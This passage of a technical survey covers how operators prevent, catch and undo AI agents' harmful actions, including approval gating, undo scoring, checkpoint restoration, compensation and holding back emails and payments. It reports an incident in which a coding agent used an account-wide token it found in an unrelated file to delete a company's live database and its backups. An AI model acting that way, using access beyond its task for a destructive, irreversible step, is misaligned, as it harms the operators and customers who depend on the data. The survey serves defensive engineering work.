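| The same, but web visits count as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The last row shows that the whole improvement, 11 more attacks caught with nine more requests, comes from treating web visits as suspicious. Without that, the five classes do no better than the crude rule of asking before every write, and they save almost no requests. Saving copies of files first, so that more edits would count as R1, removed just one request from the ordinary runs.

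The 29 of 29 result also isn't a success rate against attacks in general. It leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to an action. A recording also can't show whether the person asked would have refused, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### POLAR's search for an undo

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines declarations with a search. A person, called the curator, first declares how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five types of relation. Each declaration has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for the curator's confidence, and compensation also has a loss $\ell$ for costs such as a cancellation fee.

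| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | $w$ |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | $w(1-\ell)$ |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Before the agent acts, POLAR goes through the planned calls from last to first and looks for a way to reverse each one, given the current state of the database. If it finds a complete undo sequence $\pi$, the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

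$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the action if there is no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose a travel company's agent plans three changes to a booking. The weights here are illustrative.

| Planned change | How to reverse it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Record that the customer is vegetarian | Clear the record | 1.00 |
| Add a bag | Remove it, while the booking is still open | 0.99 |
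| Change the flight | Change it back for a fee | 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855 |

The weakest step scores 0.855, so the agent may proceed. With a loss of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the flight change would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the plan. If the booking had closed, or if the agent also planned to email the customer a voucher, the score would be 0.

Taking the minimum prevents several safe steps from offsetting a permanent one, but it ignores how losses add up. Ten flight changes with ten fees also score 0.855. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed. The score also combines loss with uncertainty, so an undo that is certain to lose 15% of the value scores the same as a perfect undo in which the curator has 85% confidence.

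### Mixed results

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service in three domains with six fairly small models, none near the frontier. For each model in each domain, they attempted 150 runs with POLAR and 150 without any safeguard. The table shows the change in average task reward with POLAR. Without it, the average reward ranged from 0.01 to 0.66.

| Domain | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
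|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

POLAR improved the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. The gains were mostly among weaker agents. Qwen3.5-27B, which did best without a safeguard in the airline and telecom tests, did worse with POLAR in all three domains.

The gains may arise because a weak agent makes many wrong changes and does better when something stops it from making changes at all. One test supports this explanation. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, of which the airline domain has none, so it blocked nearly every change. One weak model's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full system. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no evidence yet that searching for an undo helps more than blocking nearly every change.

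In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because they have effects outside the system. Customers may well have wanted these actions. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the results don't show how much damage POLAR prevented or how often it was wrong to intervene.

The threshold also matters a great deal in some domains. Of the logged airline decisions for which POLAR had at least one possible undo to score, 37% reached 0.80 and all reached 0.50.

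### Counting the tools

An operator can make a rougher judgment before the agent even starts. *Revisable by Design* defines the reversibility ratio of a task as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tools whose effects are nil or exactly reversible}}{\text{all tools available for the task}}$$

If six of an agent's eight tools only read data or make exactly reversible changes, its ratio is 0.75. An agent with every tool in Waghmare and Sufi's registry would have a ratio of about 0.68, if R0 and R1 count as reversible.

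The paper derives from this that a run of $n$ steps will on average include at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that nobody can reverse for free. With a ratio of 0.75, that is at least ten such actions in a run of 40 steps. But the ratio is based on the tools the agent has, not the calls it makes. The same agent could spend 39 steps reading and send one email, or send 40 emails. The formula holds only if irreversible tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls, on average, as they do of its tools.

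The experiments used simulated tools and a simulated user, who changed the instructions partway through a task. The agent then had to undo whatever conflicted with the new instructions. A separate copy of the agent's model rated the results from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.70 when all the tools were reversible, 3.06 when 75% were, 2.84 when 50% were and 2.92 when 25% were. Most of the decline came with the first few irreversible tools. Some of it probably had nothing to do with undoing, because the average for an agent that knew the final instructions from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36.

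The ratio is still a useful prompt to remove tools a task doesn't need. Without an email tool, the company's agent would have had more trouble emailing 40 customers, though it might have managed with a script. The ratio counts a tool that runs any command as one tool, whatever the commands can do.

### Written declarations or a model's judgment

Anyone can read a declaration, and it gives the same answer every time. An administrator who disagrees with a label can find it and change it. However, declarations go out of date when a tool changes, and somebody has to write them for each new system. They also work poorly for general tools. A declaration for "run a command" either covers everything the command might do, and so blocks harmless actions such as listing files, or needs a separate rule for each safe command.

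Treating unknown tools as irreversible protects against missing declarations but not incomplete ones. If POLAR's curator records that reopening a ticket reverses closing it, but forgets that closing it also emails the customer, POLAR will approve closing the ticket.

Software can also learn from experience which changes are permanent, as in the method described earlier, which scores states by how late they tend to occur. This needs no curator, but permanent changes have to occur for the software to learn from them, which is acceptable in a test environment and damaging anywhere else.

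A third option is to have a language model review each action beforehand. Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model, which reviewed each proposed change. This improved on the unguarded agent in 9 of the 18 combinations, compared with 8 for POLAR. POLAR did better than the reviewing model with all six models in the airline domain, and the reviewing model did better in 10 of the other 12 combinations, though many of the differences were small. A current model would presumably do better, but reviewing every change would still add delay and expense.

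A company could combine the two methods by using declarations for its common tools and a model for scripts and commands. It could also let the model make a declared class stricter but never more lenient. For declared tools, a mistake by the model would then cause an unnecessary request for approval rather than a permanent change.

### The cost of asking and the cost of not asking

Suppose an action has a probability $p$ of being a mistake, the mistake would cost $L$ after whatever recovery is possible, and asking somebody costs $c$. If that person would catch the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

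$$pL > c$$

If one action in 200 is a mistake and asking a person first costs $2 of their time, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $400. Mistakenly deleting the only copy of the customer records would cost far more than that. Mistakenly sending a customer a thank-you note would cost less, although it is just as irreversible. An agent can reverse a server shutdown in a minute, but the shutdown can still interrupt thousands of sales. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace a judgment of severity.

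A company loses more by refusing an action outright than by asking first, because refusing a correct action forfeits its whole value. A ban can still make sense in a closed system. Daum and colleagues mention a 1997 planner for autonomous spacecraft that could use irreversible actions only to repair failures. But a shop's agent is less useful if it can't process returns. POLAR can be set to ask the customer to confirm instead of refusing, which seems much better suited to retail, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable results for this setting.

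Someone who has to approve many harmless actions may well stop reading the requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, about 85% of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have stopped at least once for approval with the session guard.

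## Restoring an earlier state

If nobody stops a harmful action in advance, the operator may still be able to return to a checkpoint from before it. How much comes back depends on what the checkpoint contains. An agent working on one machine changes three kinds of state:

- **files**, including settings and databases on the disk
- **running programs** and the contents of their memory
- **the agent's context**, meaning its instructions, earlier messages and tool results.

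Services outside the machine, such as a bank or a mail provider, keep their own state, and restoring the machine doesn't change it.

The restored pieces also have to match. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that patches a vulnerable file, tests it, and records that the tests passed. A restore that brings back the old file but keeps the record combines two genuine pieces that never existed at the same time, and the agent may then submit the vulnerable file without testing it again.

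### Restoring files and context together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that saves both whenever the model is about to make a decision. The checkpoint at step $t$ is the pair

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of its working folder. If the agent gets stuck, it can rewind:

1. The agent receives a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each, and chooses one.
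2. It writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt, such as which explanations it has ruled out.
3. AgentRewind reverts later edits, puts back deleted files and removes new ones.
4. It reloads the old context from its log, without running the earlier tool calls again, and adds the note.
5. The agent continues from there.

In one test, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomy images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that it had to preserve. A wrong setting made the cataloguing tool overwrite all six. Without AgentRewind, the agent tried to recreate them, but the new files didn't match the originals. When the researchers reset everything after each failure, the agent got the six files back but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed 26 times in a row. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before the cataloguing,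 kept the repairs, and finished the task.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. They also removed parts of it to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewinds the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Rewinds the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Rewinds both, but without the note | 51.2% |

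Rewinding only the context was considerably worse than not rewinding at all. This is a reason for caution with the "rewind" button in many agent products, which may shorten the conversation but leave the files unchanged.

The gain was smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In another test, the researchers continued 50 failed runs, each from identical copies of its final state. AgentRewind succeeded on 30% of them, compared with 8% for an agent that simply tried again. In the engineering tasks, the agent learned from a checking program which requirement it had failed. Agents doing real work often have no such program, and an agent won't rewind if it doesn't notice its mistake.

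AgentRewind covers only the working folder. In the case of the agent that moved the customer records, AgentRewind could remove `copy.sh` and any export files in that folder. The job table is elsewhere on the disk, so the nightly job would remain and fail every night because its script was missing. The copying process, the service account and the emails would also remain.

### Adding running programs

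Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, save running programs as well. They built their system to recover from crashes while training agents. Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Belayer saves a checkpoint as follows:

1. It waits until the agent's current action has finished.
2. It freezes every process in the container.
3. It copies all the files that have changed since the container started.
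4. It saves the processes and their memory, using a Linux tool called CRIU.
5. If both copies succeed, it marks the checkpoint as ready and links it to the agent's context at that moment. Otherwise it discards the new checkpoint and keeps the previous one.

Freezing the processes ensures that the files and the memory come from the same moment. To restore a checkpoint, Belayer discards the failed container and creates a new one from the original image. It puts the saved files in place before restarting the processes, so that the programs find the files they were using. It then reloads the matching context.

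To test this, Zhou and colleagues scheduled 600 crashes at random times. Seven came after the work had finished. In the other 593 cases, the final files and memory matched those of an uninterrupted run. Belayer had a checkpoint ready in 530 of these cases and restarted from the beginning in the other 63. This is strong evidence that the procedure works, although the tests used only three artificial sequences of six actions each.

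Full checkpoints can be slow. Saving one after every action made runs 12.5% longer with a solid-state drive and 277% longer with a hard disk, compared with runs that had neither checkpoints nor crashes. Belayer therefore saves a checkpoint only when

$$p \cdot C \geq O$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the next step fails, $C$ is the time it would take to redo the unsaved work, and $O$ is the expected delay from the checkpoint. Much of the checkpoint can be saved while the model writes its next response, so $O$ is often small. If the next step has a 1% chance of failing and the unsaved work would take 300 seconds to redo, a checkpoint is worthwhile if it delays the agent by no more than three seconds. With this rule, the increases fell to 2.1% and 21.6%.

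Restoring the newest checkpoint works for crashes, which are obvious as soon as they happen. A mistake may go unnoticed for days, and by then the newest checkpoint contains it. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe a document for which checkpoint A holds an approved version and checkpoint B holds a later edit that failed a required check. Software that always restores the newest checkpoint will choose B. An operator therefore needs to keep several checkpoints and a record of which ones were sound.

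Belayer also relies on sandboxes that prevent the agent from changing anything outside its container. That is reasonable in training, but an agent that has to email customers or pay invoices can't work that way.

### What coding assistants leave out

Commercial tools usually save less than Belayer does. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic, Tabnine, Cursor (from July 2025), Replit and Google, and on Wu and colleagues' description of Hermes, a general-purpose agent.

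| Tool | Gaps and side effects |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Leaves out files changed by shell commands, most edits by sub-agents, most edits made outside the session, and linked files |
| Tabnine's command-line agent | Saves no checkpoint before shell commands, or at all when the agent runs without approvals; restores every file or none |
| Cursor | Leaves out edits that the user made by hand |
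| Replit | Removes all later changes to the app; reverts the database only if the user chooses to |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Leaves out external systems, and data shared across a user's sessions or the whole application |
| Hermes | Leaves out files over 10 MB; rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation |

If the company had used Claude Code to move the customer records, rewinding would not remove the export files, because a shell script created them. It would probably also leave the sub-agent's copy in place. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days. Anthropic describes rewinding as a quick way to recover within a session and recommends Git for permanent history.

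These limits are sensible for a programmer who wants to undo the last few edits. But a user who sees "Restore code" in a menu may wrongly assume that it reverses everything the agent did.

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for mismatches that could affect the task. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the restored state no longer matched something the checkpoint didn't cover. In 28%, the checkpoint combined files and history from different moments. All of those cases came from Hermes and from Cline, a coding assistant that lets users restore the files and the task history separately. Neither problem occurred with E2B, which saves a sandbox's whole disk and memory. These figures count hazards rather than actual harm, but they suggest that partial checkpoints are unreliable in ordinary use.

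Recovery can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in plain text boxes, but Safari didn't, and none restored text in a rich text editor.

### When other people have worked since

Even an exact restore can be wrong, because it also erases later work by other people or agents, such as the clerks' changes to the customer records. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint on Cursor's forum that undoing one agent's changes also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

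Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file:

- **Snapshot restoration** replaces the file with the copy saved before the edit.
- **Conditional restoration** does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did.
- **Three-way merge** compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, then removes the agent's change and keeps the others, provided they don't overlap.

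Suppose a file lists a shop's opening hours and its phone number. The agent wrongly changes the closing time from 5 to 6, and later a colleague corrects the phone number. Snapshot restoration brings back the right closing time but also the wrong phone number. Conditional restoration changes nothing and leaves the problem to a person. A merge changes the closing time back to 5 and keeps the corrected number.

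| What happened after the agent's edit | Snapshot | Conditional | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

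Waghmare and Sufi tried each combination on four files, for 36 observations. In 12 more, the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it blocked the agent's edit. All 48 went as expected. The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the results show how each method behaves rather than how often it would succeed in an office. The edits also ran one at a time.

The tests of Git and of SQLite, a small database program, produced some less obvious failures. A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, and a common way to undo one is to move the project back by one commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented the error. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo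 restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

In SQLite, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the saved state would have shown no problem. A proper check has to confirm both that the agent's change is gone and that later work is still there.

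A conditional update avoids this kind of loss for individual values. Suppose the agent wrongly changed a customer's city from Leeds to York:

```
UPDATE customers SET city = 'Leeds'
WHERE id = 7 AND city = 'York';
```

The command restores the old city only if the record still contains the agent's value. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, such updates worked when somebody had changed a different row but did nothing when somebody had changed the same row, so the newer value survived.

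### Removing one action and re-running the rest

A merge or a conditional update does not repair later work that relied on the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent enters a wrong exchange rate in a settings file on Monday, and a program uses it to calculate 200 invoices on Tuesday. Correcting the rate leaves the invoices wrong. Restoring the disk to its Monday state removes them, along with everything else people did on Tuesday.

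*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) addresses this problem for an email server. The server logs what its users do, such as receiving or deleting a message. After a mistake, the operator rewinds the whole server, repairs the fault, and replays the users' actions on the repaired system. The replay can have a different result from the original. For example, if the repair adds a virus filter, a message that somebody has already read may disappear. The server compensates by explaining the change to the user.

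Replaying everything is wasteful if the mistake affected only a few files. Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) describe in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, replays only what it has to. While a computer is running normally, Retro records which actions read and wrote which files, much as Agent-Warden does, and keeps earlier versions of the files. After a break-in, the repair goes as follows:

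1. An administrator identifies the unwanted action.
2. Retro returns the files that the action changed to their earlier versions.
3. It finds the later actions that used those files and runs them again with the corrected contents.
4. If an action's output changes, Retro goes on to whatever used that output. If an action's input turns out to be the same as before, Retro skips it.

With the wrong exchange rate, Retro would restore the old rate and recalculate the 200 invoices, leaving Tuesday's unrelated work alone.

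Skipping unchanged inputs also reduces the dependence explosion. In the earlier example of the shared log file, Retro could re-run the 30 programs without the nightly job's line. If their output files were the same as before, Retro would not have to re-run anything that later read them. Unlike a mark, a re-run gives direct evidence of whether the agent influenced a file.

However, Retro's record-keeping slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced between 4 and 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload. Few operators would accept that overhead on a server where an agent occasionally makes a mistake.

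Aire, described in *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013), extends the idea to several web services. Each service logs its requests and repairs its own data. If a repair changes something the service previously sent to another, it sends a request to cancel or replace the old one. The receiving service can accept or reject the repair, and if it is offline, the message waits. Aire is close to the shared rollback infrastructure that Chan, Wei and colleagues proposed for agents, but it works only between services that have adopted it.

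Re-running is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program, because the model is more likely to produce different output from the same input. A difference after a repair may therefore not come from the repair. When Wu and colleagues re-ran agents from restored checkpoints, the results differed in a way that mattered to the task in 68% of cases. If another agent had written the covering letters for the 200 invoices, re-running it could change the wording of all of them, including parts unrelated to the exchange rate.

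### Payments missing from the checkpoint

A restored agent has no record of any message, payment or order it sent after the checkpoint, but the recipient still does. Fault-tolerance researchers call this the output commit problem. Before a system that can roll back sends anything to the outside world, it should make sure it can recover the state it is sending from.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $500.

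| Time | Event | Agent's record | Total paid by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A manager approves the invoice, and the software saves a checkpoint | Approved, not paid | $0 |
| 10:01 | The agent pays, using reference A17 | Approved, paid | $500 |
| 10:02 | A fault stops the agent before the next checkpoint | None | $500 |
| 10:03 | The software restores the 10:00 checkpoint | Approved, not paid | $500 |
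| 10:04 | The agent pays again, using reference B52 | Approved, paid | $1,000 |

Many payment services reject a request that repeats an earlier reference number, which prevents a duplicate payment when a program resends exactly the same request. A language model that tries again after a restore tends to write a new request with a new number, so the bank processes both as ordinary payments. Zheng and colleagues reproduced this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore led to a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

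In this example, the software could create the reference number itself and save it in the 10:00 checkpoint. The second payment would then have the same number as the first, and the bank could reject it. This works only if the outside service rejects duplicates, and an ordinary email system will deliver the same message twice.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't help. If the software records the invoice as paid and then fails before sending the payment, the supplier never gets the money. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed online resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. The rates are high because the researchers placed the failure at the worst possible moment, but the results show that the systems had little other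 protection.

In Wu and colleagues' broader tests, only 2.3% of runs left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of. Few of the benchmark tasks involved outside services, so the rate is presumably higher for an agent that handles payments or email.

Restoring a checkpoint can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and the software then restores a checkpoint from before the deletion. The approval now looks unused. If the receiving service checks only that the approval is genuine, the agent can use it a second time, possibly for something the manager never approved. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a service that made only this check accepted both attempts to reuse an approval, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

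Restoring a backup can also undo a cleanup. If an administrator deletes the agent's nightly job and later restores the server from a backup made before the deletion, the job comes back and starts copying records again.

Zheng and colleagues found reports of problems with side effects, such as repeated tool calls, for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Their proposed solution, ACRFence, would keep a log of irreversible calls that a restore doesn't rewind. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log:

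- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, such as the same amount to the same supplier, the agent gets the recorded result and nothing goes out.
- If the purpose is different, ACRFence blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval or credential, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues have tested the failures but have not yet built the log. The comparison could be difficult in practice, because a company may owe the same supplier $500 twice in one month, and the second payment would look much like a duplicate. A crash can also happen after the bank accepts a payment but before the log records the result. As in Agent libOS, the accurate entry would then be "unknown", and somebody would have to ask the bank.

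### A backup within the agent's reach

A checkpoint is also useless if the agent can delete it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, learned this from an incident that the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026. A coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume contained the live database.

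The deletion took about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, initially reported losing new customer sign-ups and three months of reservations.

PocketOS had several protections that should have prevented this or made it easy to reverse:

- **Limited access.** Railway offers access tokens that work for only one project. The agent found a token, in an unrelated file according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, that gave access to the whole account.
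- **Delayed deletion.** Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before it permanently deleted a volume. The agent sent its request through an older programming interface, which deleted the volume at once.
- **Backups.** SecureWorld reports that the backups were on the same volume as the database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, explains that the deletion extended to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

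The backups would have helped if the database had been corrupted or someone had made a bad change to it, but they didn't help here because the agent's token could remove both the database and PocketOS's access to the backups in one request.

PocketOS got its data back, although Railway had at first indicated that it couldn't recover the database or any backups (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Crane then reached Railway's chief executive, whose staff restored the data within 30 minutes, according to Leib. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. The recovery could not reverse the roughly 30 hours of disruption for PocketOS and the rental companies that depend on it.

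Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. But PocketOS could not have relied on Railway to restore its data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent.

In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. According to the reply, the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

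Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to backups. This gives customers time to notice a deleted volume, but an agent with access to a database can still delete its records. To protect the customer records, the company would need a backup under a separate account that the agent cannot reach with its own identity or any credential on its server. It should also practise restoring that backup without the provider's help.

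## Compensating for actions and holding them back

A backup under a separate account would protect the customer records, but it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. When an agent's action affects another organisation's system, the operator can try to compensate for it afterwards, or use software to hold the action back until there is good reason to let it go ahead.

### A trip that fails at step four

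Database researchers worked on the first approach long before agents existed. A database transaction normally either completes in full or changes nothing, but guaranteeing this can mean locking other users out of the data until it finishes. That is impractical for a job that lasts hours or involves several companies. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides the job into steps $T_1, \ldots, T_n$, which take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating action $C_i$. If step $j$ fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, so the whole sequence is

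$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, \; C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to a group of agents that book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose the fourth of the five bookings fails because the hotel in Cologne is full. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Step | Result | Compensation | Amount the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight to Berlin, $700 | Booked | Cancel it (third) | $150 |
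| 2. Berlin hotel, $480 | Booked | Cancel it (second) | $0 |
| 3. Train to Cologne, $60 | Booked | Cancel it (first) | $20 |
| 4. Cologne hotel | Failed | None | – |
| 5. Flight home | Not attempted | None | – |

The sequence in which an agent undoes its steps matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that creates a customer record and then adds an order to it may have to delete the order before the database will let it delete the record.

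Each cancellation can fail too. If each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three succeed is $0.98^3 \approx 0.94$, so about one failed trip in 17 would leave at least one booking in place. With 20 completed steps, the chance of undoing them all falls to 67%. Trying again helps if the airline's server was briefly down, but not if the deadline for cancelling has passed.

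Even if all three cancellations succeed, the traveller loses $170 and may wait days for the refunds. The airline still has a record of the cancelled booking, and the traveller's inbox still has the confirmation and cancellation emails. Other people may also have acted on the bookings before they were cancelled. A colleague may have arranged a meeting in Berlin, and the hotel may have turned away another guest. A saga can't prevent this, because each step takes effect before anyone knows whether the later ones will work.

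### Where an agent gets its compensations

The developer of an ordinary booking website can write each compensation in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its software has to put the saga together while the agent works. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an add-on for existing agents that looks for each compensation in three places, in this order:

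1. The agent's developer can list pairs of tools, such as `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`.
2. The tool's author can name the compensating tool in the tool's MCP description.
3. Otherwise, a language model picks one from the tools available.

RAC also logs every tool call with its inputs and results. It needs the log because cancelling a flight requires the confirmation number the airline returned. The log also gives the order in which to compensate.

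When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault seems temporary, then queries a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC compensates for everything the agent has done and adds a summary to the agent's context. The agent can then continue without working out the recovery itself.

Two of RAC's design choices are risky. First, if RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, since otherwise RAC would raise an error whenever an agent printed a line of text. But RAC therefore treats an email with no listed compensation as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, under which an unclassified tool counts as irreversible, is much safer, though it leads to more requests for approval. Second, RAC's published pseudocode stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. If the railway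 refused to cancel the train ticket, the Berlin hotel and the flight would stay booked until somebody stepped in.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead derive the undo from recorded states in *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair failures in cloud systems without human help. Before each change, STRATUS saves the old state of the affected resource on a stack, and an undo agent can later reverse the changes, starting with the most recent. This suits Kubernetes, a common platform for running cloud software, because an administrator describes the state she wants and the platform adjusts the system to match. To undo a change, STRATUS can resubmit the old description, which is closer to restoring the old state than to compensating for the change.

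STRATUS allows an action only if it has an undo. Where possible, it replaces a destructive action with a recoverable one, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also limits each attempted repair to 20 commands and lets only one agent make changes at a time. To decide whether to keep a repair, it calculates the severity of the system's problems before and after:

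$$\mu = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service commitments, $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the $w$'s are weights. If severity has risen, STRATUS undoes the whole repair. In one example, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that a repair never leaves severity above its starting level if the undo is exact. The proof doesn't cover what happens during the repair, and customer requests that failed while severity was at 30 are not recovered. Severity also doesn't count harm that triggers no alert, such as an unwanted change to a customer's address. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains impractical for some changes, including those that involve outside systems.

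### How well compensation has worked

| System | Source of the undo | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | Four scheduling problems, March 2025 | Mostly qualitative |
| STRATUS | Recorded states | Two sets of cloud failures | At least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents |
| RAC | Developers, tool authors or a language model | Customer service and scheduling | 97% to 100% success in customer service |

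The SagaLLM tests involved planning how to get relatives to a Thanksgiving dinner and friends to a wedding, so they produced schedules rather than bookings. After a traffic alert at 1 p.m., DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport, although under the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. Such errors matter for compensation because an agent that loses track of what it has done can't reliably undo it. SagaLLM addresses this by keeping a permanent log outside the model's context, but the tests don't show whether its cancellations would work with a real airline.

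STRATUS's advantage held across three models, all now old. Chen and colleagues attribute much of it to the agents' ability to undo a failed repair and try another.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM. They first had to fix SagaLLM's published code, so the original may have behaved differently. In customer service, the two had similar success rates, but the benchmark also counts handing a difficult case to a human as a success. In the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99% of cases without handing them to a human, and SagaLLM completed 2%.

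The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each one three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but the machines stay broken | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
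| Book three flights, the last of which always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The third task is most like the trip to Germany, because the agent has to cancel the first two flights. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to conclude much, but they give little support for compensation on the task that tests it most directly. RAC relied on the model to find the compensations here. Pairs declared by a developer might work better, but the researchers didn't report testing them on the flights.

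### Atomix and the order of work

Compensation can't help with an email to an outsider, so the email has to be held back. Holding messages back is also the standard solution to the output commit problem. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts an agent's effects into classes and holds back the ones it can't reverse.

| Effect | Example | While the agent works | If the work fails |
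|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix stores the change without making it | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | The tool makes the reservation | Atomix cancels it |
| Irreversible | Sending a confirmation email | Atomix holds the request | The email never goes out |

Atomix also handles several agents that use the same resources. Suppose agents A and B are both changing one hotel reservation, and each plans to email the guest.

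1. Each agent's work forms a transaction with an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order. A's epoch is 7 and B's is 8.
2. A wrapper around each tool records what the agent reads and what it may change. When an agent tries to send its email, Atomix holds the request and replies that the email is in a queue.
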